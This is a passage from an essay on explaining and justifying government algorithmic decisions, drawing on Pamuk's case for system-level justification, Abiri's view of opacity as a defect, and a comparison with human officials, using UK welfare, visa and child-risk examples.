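
The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that governments have been offering the wrong kind of explanation. The paper begins with the American "Catch and Revoke" policy of 2025, in which the State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups and revoked visas.

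A student might learn from an individual explanation that she would have kept her visa if she had not posted a certain phrase. Other students could then avoid the phrase, but they wouldn't learn whether the rule was justified. Publishing the model's technical details would mostly help experts, on whom everyone else would then depend. Pamuk wants officials to explain instead how the developers defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used for training, how many mistaken revocations the government will accept to catch one real supporter, and which nationalities bear the mistakes.

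Pamuk separates five things that someone can justify: the decision in one case, the rule behind it, the system's goal, how well the developers trained it for that goal, and its effects on society. The usual explanations cover the first two. A system-level justification covers the last three, which voters can argue about without understanding the model. Courts can check a system against existing law, but whether its burdens fall fairly is partly a political question. England's exam formula, for example, broke no anti-discrimination rules, according to Pamuk, but the public rejected it as one more advantage for private schools.

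The advances model offers a small test of this idea, because the department's analysis comes close to a system-level justification. It states a purpose, gives some error rates and argues that the checks are proportionate. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department committed to publishing its analysis of bias after criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The department later told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. It credited its controls as a whole with preventing far more fraud. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, could then question whether the model was proportionate. A 60-year-old with a letter explaining her own delayed advance could not have made that argument, because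 she would not have known that the model flagged her age group 2.8 times as often.

Publishing a lot of information does not guarantee such a debate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania released data, methods and outside evaluations of a tool that scores the risk of child maltreatment. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk complains that the argument has stayed among academics because county officials never publicly defended their trade-offs. A justification can also be too vague to contest. "Protecting public money" would justify any fraud check, so people need figures such as the £5 million to have a specific claim to dispute.

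Pamuk makes a strong case that individual explanations are not enough for democratic debate, but a much weaker one for doing without them. Even a perfect public defence of the Arkansas system's goals would not have exposed the error in Ethel Jacobs's care.

### Opacity as a defect in itself

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) objects to opacity even when a system makes no mistakes. Abiri treats legitimacy as a belief that people form partly from reasons they can understand. Without such reasons, even correct decisions look arbitrary to them, so better accuracy does not solve the problem.

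Abiri does not require an explanation for every output. When an agency cannot provide one, it can publish stable principles stating what the system is for and what it will not do, send short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. Canada's impact assessment does little of this for a visa applicant, despite the decision tree behind it.

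The experiment with German refusal letters supports this link between reasons and acceptance, but even an empty reason made people more accepting. If legitimacy is only a belief, an agency could create it with a reassuring letter and change nothing else. Abiri's argument is therefore strongest if it requires reasons to be true and open to challenge. On that reading, a secret but accurate system is still defective, because the people under it have no good grounds for accepting its authority, even if they do.

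### Are human officials any better?

A defender of these systems can point out that officials are opaque too. Nobody can inspect a visa officer's mind, and experiments have found that people demand less explanation from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The baffling refusals described on Reddit came from officers. A government that drops a model because it cannot explain the model's decisions may go back to relying on people whose biases it has never measured.

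One reply is that a model works at a far larger scale than a prejudiced official, who affects only the files they handle. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the advances model scores almost a million claims a year. That scale is a strong reason to test models and publish their error rates, and it makes testing easier, because a million scores reveal disparities that would not show up in a few hundred files. It does not show that each automated decision needs a fuller explanation than a human one. A written rule that thousands of officials follow, such as the Dutch repayment rules, works at the same scale and deserves the same scrutiny.

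Uniformity matters because it removes the chance of a different answer. Suppose each official wrongly refuses an honest applicant 20% of the time, independently of the others. Someone who applies three times has a 0.8% chance of being refused every time. A model that always wrongly refuses the same 20% of honest applicants will refuse them however often they apply. But officials' mistakes are seldom independent, since colleagues share training, guidance, prejudices and sometimes a refusal template. Uniformity also has a benefit, because a person's result no longer depends on which official handles the file. The argument about uniformity is strong only where a model decides alone or staff rarely depart from its decision.

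Pamuk adds that automation removes the chance to speak to a person and argue one's own case. An official's account of their reasons may be incomplete or even wrong, but they can listen to a new fact and change their mind. This is the best of the three replies where people can argue their case to an official, but it has little force for a visa applicant abroad who never meets the officer. In Britain, the old appointments let every claimant speak to someone, but claimants had to attend before getting any money.

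Keeping a person in the process does not fully restore the conversation either. British staff and Canadian officers do not see the program's reasons, which protects applicants from officials who trust the computer too much but also means that officials cannot pass the reasons on. Parker describes another British system, which flagged families at risk, where frontline workers did not know what to tell a family when nothing had happened to it. An agency could avoid part of this problem by waiting until officials have decided a case before showing them why the system picked it. Officials could then judge the file for themselves and still answer a claimant who asked, "Why me?", at least where the answer would not help someone commit fraud.
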